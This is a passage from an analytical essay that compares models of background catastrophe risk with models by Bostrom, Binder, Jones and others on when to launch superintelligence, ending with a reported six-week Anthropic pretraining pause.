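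None of these averages amounts to a collapse, but they come from a period of limited warming and mostly working governments. They largely leave out wars, mass migration and abrupt changes such as the failure of a major ocean current. *Climate Endgame*, by Luke Kemp and others, argued that researchers had neglected such outcomes, especially for warming above 3°C. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Bill Gates, a large funder of clean energy, wrote in October 2025 that climate change would be serious, particularly for poor countries, but would not lead to humanity's demise.

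Ord and Gates are discussing something much worse than the widespread state failures that Steel and colleagues call a "broken world", so their views are compatible with serious concern about civilization. For a baseline, it seems reasonable to assume that warming slows growth and modestly raises the hazard rate. The tournament's forecasts for all causes should already include that increase, so adding it would count it twice.

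### Fifty years of growth and risk

The table combines two annual growth rates with two annual hazard rates over 50 years. Growth of 1.5 percent is a little below the central forecasts (2 percent would multiply income by 2.7), and 0.5 percent represents a long stagnation. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent is close to the superforecasters' figure, while 1 percent is much higher but still consistent with the 81 years since 1945. The probabilities in the last column are invented to show the method.

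| Growth per year | Hazard rate per year | Income per person if no catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe | Probability of this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.1 times today's | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.3 times today's | 95% | 15% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 2.1 times today's | 61% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.3 times today's | 61% | 10% |

To find the overall risk, multiply the chance of catastrophe in each case by the probability of the case, then add the results. The low hazard rate has a total probability of 85 percent and the high one 15 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is

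0.85 × 4.9% + 0.15 × 39% = 10%

Using only the most likely case would give a risk of 5 percent. The high hazard rate is improbable, but it accounts for nearly three fifths of the total.

Averaging the hazard rates first works well enough over 50 years, giving an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, but it overstates the risk over 500 years. It then gives a 31 percent chance of no catastrophe, while the correct mixture gives 52 percent. This is because worlds with a high hazard rate mostly suffer a catastrophe early, so a world that has avoided one for centuries probably had the low rate.

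A single trend line would leave out the risk of catastrophe in the same mixture. After 50 years, there is a 70 percent chance that income has doubled without a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that it has grown by less than a third, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe has occurred. If a catastrophe left income at half of today's level, average income would be 1.8 times today's. Steady growth of 1.15 percent a year gives the same average, but a graph of it would look like mildly disappointing progress and would not show the 10 percent chance that hundreds of millions of people die.

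Income per person is also a poor measure of a catastrophe because it leaves out the dead. English wages rose after the Black Death, when workers were scarce. A baseline should therefore report the chance of catastrophe separately from average income.

Growth and risk may also be connected. In the table, stagnation is much more likely when the hazard rate is high, as it would be if poor and angry countries fought more wars. The chance of both stagnation and a catastrophe is then 4.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if the overall probabilities were the same but growth and risk were unconnected. Climate economists have faced a similar problem. The US government had relied on five separate scenarios. The projections used in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* replace these with probabilities for population, income and emissions that account for how each affects the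 others.

Over a ten-year delay, income would rise by 16 or 5 percent at the two growth rates, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 or nearly 10 percent at the two hazard rates.

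## How the baseline changes the case for faster or slower AI

Each year without superintelligence, people die of ordinary causes and a catastrophe might strike, but the extra time may help researchers make the technology safe. How much the baseline matters to this trade-off depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future.

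### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

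(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The baseline has little effect on this result. If ordinary medicine gave people 80 more years instead of 40, the threshold would fall only to 94 percent. The result depends far more on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The threshold also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom's middle case discounts each later year of life by 3 percent. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years about 18, so the threshold drops to 44 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 72 percent.

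### Launching later instead of never

Most people who want to slow AI down want a delay, and Bostrom's next model covers that case. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the 40-year average. After a successful launch the rate is m₁, 0.07 percent. Safety research reduces the risk of disaster at a continuous rate r. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

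(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by about a tenth of its current value each year (r = 0.1), that level is 19 percent. The model then implies launching immediately if the initial risk is 10 percent, and waiting about nine years if it is 50 percent. Slower progress in reducing the risk can shorten the wait, because each year of waiting removes less of it. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, an immediate launch would be best under the model even with an initial risk of 50 percent.

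Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan but assumes that many people die too early, since most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With the actual death rate, an initial risk of 10 percent that shrank by a tenth each year would justify waiting a few years.

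### What happens if death rates fall or double

Bostrom's fuller model assumes that safety research speeds up once superintelligence is technically possible, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, superintelligence is already possible, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The model also discounts the future, assumes life is twice as good after the launch, and gives each extra year of life slightly less value than the one before. The table shows Bostrom's figures for the best length of pause in this scenario at four levels of initial AI risk.

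| Death rate during the pause | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubled to 1 in 20 | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Down to 1 in 1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Down to 1 in 1,400, with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

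The best pause is shorter in a more dangerous world and longer if ageing is cured. But pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years appear so often because safety progress slows down at exactly those points in the scenario, so the lengths depend heavily on a schedule of safety progress that Bostrom chose for illustration.

He thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise than fall. AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or might provoke a war, while new medicines would need years of trials. Still, doubling the death rate would require an extra 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. That is about 25 times the background risk that superforecasters' answers imply, even assuming that every catastrophe would kill everyone.

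### How likely is a cure for ageing without superintelligence?

Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail.

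The omission matters even in the simplest model. If there were a 10 percent chance that ordinary research would give everyone now alive the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the threshold would drop from 97 to 87 percent. With a 30 percent chance, the threshold would be 68 percent. Life expectancy gains at the pace the United Nations expects, about 1.4 years a decade, would hardly change the threshold.

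In his reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He said that technical progress had been slow so far, that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work. He gave no numbers. The past record partly supports his low expectations, since most gains in life expectancy have come from preventing early deaths, not from slowing ageing. But it can't rule out a breakthrough, and the probability of one needn't be very high to change his results.

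Another objection is that, in the model, everyone who survives the launch gains the 1,400 years. If only a tenth of people received them and the rest lived out their normal lives, the threshold would be 77 percent. Some readers also feared that a few powerful people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, with results worse than death. The model does not include this possibility.

### Preferences, consent and future generations

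In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. Häggström expects most people to be baffled by the idea of accepting a high risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but many would surely refuse that trade. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

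Bostrom's paper sometimes favours launching AI immediately even at a 95 percent risk of disaster, but only in its simpler models and only if safety research achieves almost nothing. Once he includes discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, the paper favours never launching if the risk is 80 percent or more and safety research makes equally little progress.

Häggström calls Bostrom's promise to leave the impersonal view for later work "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out each part's implications separately is useful. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but a weaker one of the paper's summary advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is easy to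 quote without its assumptions.

The two sides also disagree about how much governments care about future people. Bostrom argues that voters and politicians give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and not much to living foreigners either. A critic replied that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

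Even a modest concern for future generations would justify a much later launch. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch in Bostrom's basic timing model comes after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent and life expectancy is 774 years. Giving up a tenth of those years would allow a launch after about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 percent.

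Another reader noted that under the simple model, a 97 percent chance of extinction is no worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people so the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable and had only shown that life expectancy breaks even there. He added that killing people by lottery might be wrong for other reasons. The person-affecting view still leaves out the descendants that the surviving 3 percent could have, which would be impossible after an extinction.

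### Astronomical waste

Bostrom had considered those descendants in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Humanity might one day support vast numbers of people in other galaxies, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But he argued that an impersonal utilitarian should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose a small fraction of those lives, whereas extinction would lose them all. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also wrote that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, so his 2026 conclusion is less of a reversal than it seems.

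The ten-million-year figure, which weighs the value of a delay against the value of safety, rests on the assumption that humanity survives the delay. If civilization faces a 0.1 percent chance of permanent destruction each year, waiting ten years lowers its chance of survival by about one percentage point. A one-point reduction in AI risk would then justify a delay of about ten years, not ten million. On the impersonal view, how long to wait therefore depends largely on the background risk.

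### Binder's rule for waiting

In 2021 Damon Binder published a very simple model of this choice, which Bostrom cites. Its only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. If h is the background risk per year and p is the risk of disaster at launch, the chance of success after waiting t years is

exp(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion h each year, but raises the second as safety research reduces p. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in 1 − p equals h. If p shrinks at a continuous rate r, that happens when

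p = h / (h + r)

With an initial AI risk of 10 percent and r at 0.1, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by about 1 percentage point. This raises the chance of a safe launch from 90 to nearly 91 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the gain is at first much larger than that risk, and waiting remains worthwhile for about 23 years, until the AI risk has fallen to 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, the gain is only slightly larger, and the best wait is about one year.

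The same calculation shows how much a wrong baseline can lower the chance of success. If the background risk is 0.1 percent, waiting 23 years gives a 97 percent chance of success, against 91 percent after one year. If it is 1 percent, waiting 23 years gives only 79 percent, against 90 percent after one year. Someone who gave the low rate an 85 percent probability and the high rate 15 percent, as in the invented example of fifty years of growth and risk, should wait about 15 years.

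Binder assumes that success ends the background risk completely. That would require superintelligence to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and every other permanent disaster. If the goal were to maximize civilization's average lifespan, and superintelligence only halved a background risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait would rise from 23 to about 30 years. If it did not reduce the risk at all, there would be no survival reason to launch it. The model also assumes that somebody can decide when to launch, and that safety keeps improving for as long as they wait.

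A single government or company may have reasons to launch earlier than is best for humanity. If a government thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it would launch once the AI risk fell to 9 percent, even if humanity would do best to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, a government that would have waited might launch at once.

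### Why the two views need different baselines

When m₁ is close to zero, Bostrom's formula is the same as Binder's, except that it uses the ordinary death rate as the yearly risk of waiting instead of the risk of a permanent catastrophe. The table compares the best waiting times on the two views, with r set to 0.1. For the person-affecting view, it adds the background risk to Bostrom's 2.5 percent death rate, as if every catastrophe killed everyone.

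| Background risk per year | Impersonal, 10% AI risk | Impersonal, 50% AI risk | Person-affecting, 10% AI risk | Person-affecting, 50% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | Launch now | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 39 years | Launch now | 9 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 17 years | Launch now | 7 years |

On the person-affecting view, ordinary deaths far outweigh the risk of collapse, so how fast medicine will improve matters much more than whether the background risk is 0.1 percent or zero. With the actual death rate of 0.75 percent, a background risk of 1 percent would make a large difference, but 0.1 percent still would not. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths barely affect the case for faster or slower AI, because new generations replace the people who die.

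The superforecasters' figure of 0.1 percent a year is also too high for Binder's model, because it covers events that kill a tenth of humanity, and people could recover from most of those. With their non-AI extinction rate of about 0.008 percent a year, the best wait in the model is about 48 years if AI risk starts at 10 percent. The model should count permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the right rate is probably between the two, but nobody has a good estimate of how often a collapse would be permanent.

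### Growth as a reason to take the risk

"The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by Charles Jones, who developed the Empty Planet model, weighs the economic gains from AI against the risk of extinction. In its simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Society decides how many years to use AI, then switches it off and keeps the income it has reached. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, because the 10 percent gain in consumption from another year then only equals the expected loss from a 1 percent risk to something worth ten times a year's consumption.

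How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of welfare, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so growth alone doesn't determine how long society should use AI.

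Longer lives strengthen the case for taking risks because, as people get richer, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does. Jones found that people may accept much larger risks of extinction if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. But he also calculated that the danger to people already alive would justify spending at least 1 percent of world output a year on reducing AI risk. Even a purely person-affecting view can therefore support much more safety work.

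The example has no economic growth without AI and no background risk. With ordinary growth of 1.5 or 2 percent a year, people would become richer anyway and have less reason to gamble on AI. A background risk that AI could remove would give them more reason to gamble.

### Passing quickly through dangerous periods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, later joined by the economist Philip Trammell, argued in "Existential Risk and Growth" that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run. They suggest that the world may be in a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy civilization but people are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare while survival stays just as valuable, so they spend more on safety, and the hazard rate, which at first rises with technology, later falls.

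If danger depends on the level of technology, total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level. At a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving a dangerous stage is 61 percent if it lasts a century and 78 percent if faster growth halves its length. Stagnation during that stage would be the worst outcome, because the risk would continue indefinitely.

This argument applies less well to superintelligence. If the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the years spent living with it, building superintelligence sooner does not reduce the risk, and may increase it if there is less time to prepare. In Binder's terms, Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a reason to worry about h, but a launch also carries the risk p. A safe period might also never come. David Thorstad has complained that people who believe in a time of perils usually assert it with little defence.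 The superforecasters' answers imply a nearly flat rate for risks other than AI, which is at most weak support for a dangerous peak.

### Alexander's estimate of disaster without AI

The writer Scott Alexander has a much more pessimistic baseline. In 2023 he estimated about a 20 percent chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50 percent chance that without AI "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of death. Otherwise, he expected some mixture of stagnation, authoritarian or mob rule, falling birth rates and genetic decline to make the world poorer and its institutions worse.

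A 50 percent chance over a century is an average of 0.69 percent a year, about seven times the superforecasters' rate. The two rates cover different outcomes, though. Venezuela lost roughly three quarters of its output between 2013 and 2020 and millions of people left, but it did not lose a tenth of its people to violence or famine. Forecasters in the tournament were not asked how likely the whole world was to decline in that way.

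The evidence Alexander linked to was weak. A critic who checked the links found that one described slowing technological progress, which is not a collapse. Another concerned the rising relative cost of services such as education, which is largely a side effect of faster productivity growth elsewhere in the economy. Others discussed political intolerance or the theory of government without showing that either would cause a society to collapse. In an earlier essay on birth rates and genetics, Alexander expected world population to still be growing slightly in 2100 and any genetic effect on intelligence to be small.

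Other forecasts do not bring the total close to 50 percent. The tournament's biology experts put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 3 percent. The economists' survey implies about a 7 percent chance of near-stagnation this century, which would still not be decline. Premodern states ended at a rate closer to Alexander's figure, but many of those endings were not collapses. His figure is best read as a personal judgement, though it could still be right, because these forecasts leave out some of the political decline he had in mind.

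His numbers do not favour rushing, and he did not think they did. He supported short, carefully designed pauses, because a 50 percent risk spread over a century is small in any one year. Binder's rule gives a wait of about 11 years with his 20 percent AI risk, a background risk of 0.69 percent a year, and safety research that cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year (r = 0.1). That holds even if every Venezuelan-style decline were permanent. If safety research cut the risk by only 2 percent a year, the rule would favour launching at once.

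### How much a pause really delays

All these models assume that a year's pause delays superintelligence by a year. That may not hold when only one company pauses, as the AI company Anthropic recently did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

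The pause did not bind other companies, so it may not postpone superintelligence by six weeks. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could reach the same capabilities while Anthropic waited. A company can also keep running smaller experiments while a large training run is delayed.

Nobody can observe how much one company's pause delays superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-week pause postpones both the dangers and the benefits by three days.

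That would greatly reduce the harm done by the pause on a person-affecting view. At 170,000 deaths a day, postponing a cure for all disease and ageing by six weeks would lead to about 7 million deaths, and postponing it by three days would lead to about 510,000. To save as many lives in expectation, a six-week postponement would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, and a three-day one by about 0.006 points.

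If AI risk were 10 percent and work reduced it by a tenth a year, six weeks of work would lower it by about 0.11 percentage points. But Anthropic's work may affect only its own models. If those accounted for a quarter of the risk, the gain would be about 0.03 points. That would easily justify delaying the benefits by three days, but not by six weeks.

A pause by every company would have a larger downside than a pause by one, because it would delay the whole field, but it could also make more systems safer. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, has proposed slowing research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up and is less likely to become permanent. He thinks the best time to pause is after superintelligence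 becomes technically possible but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers could test the actual system.
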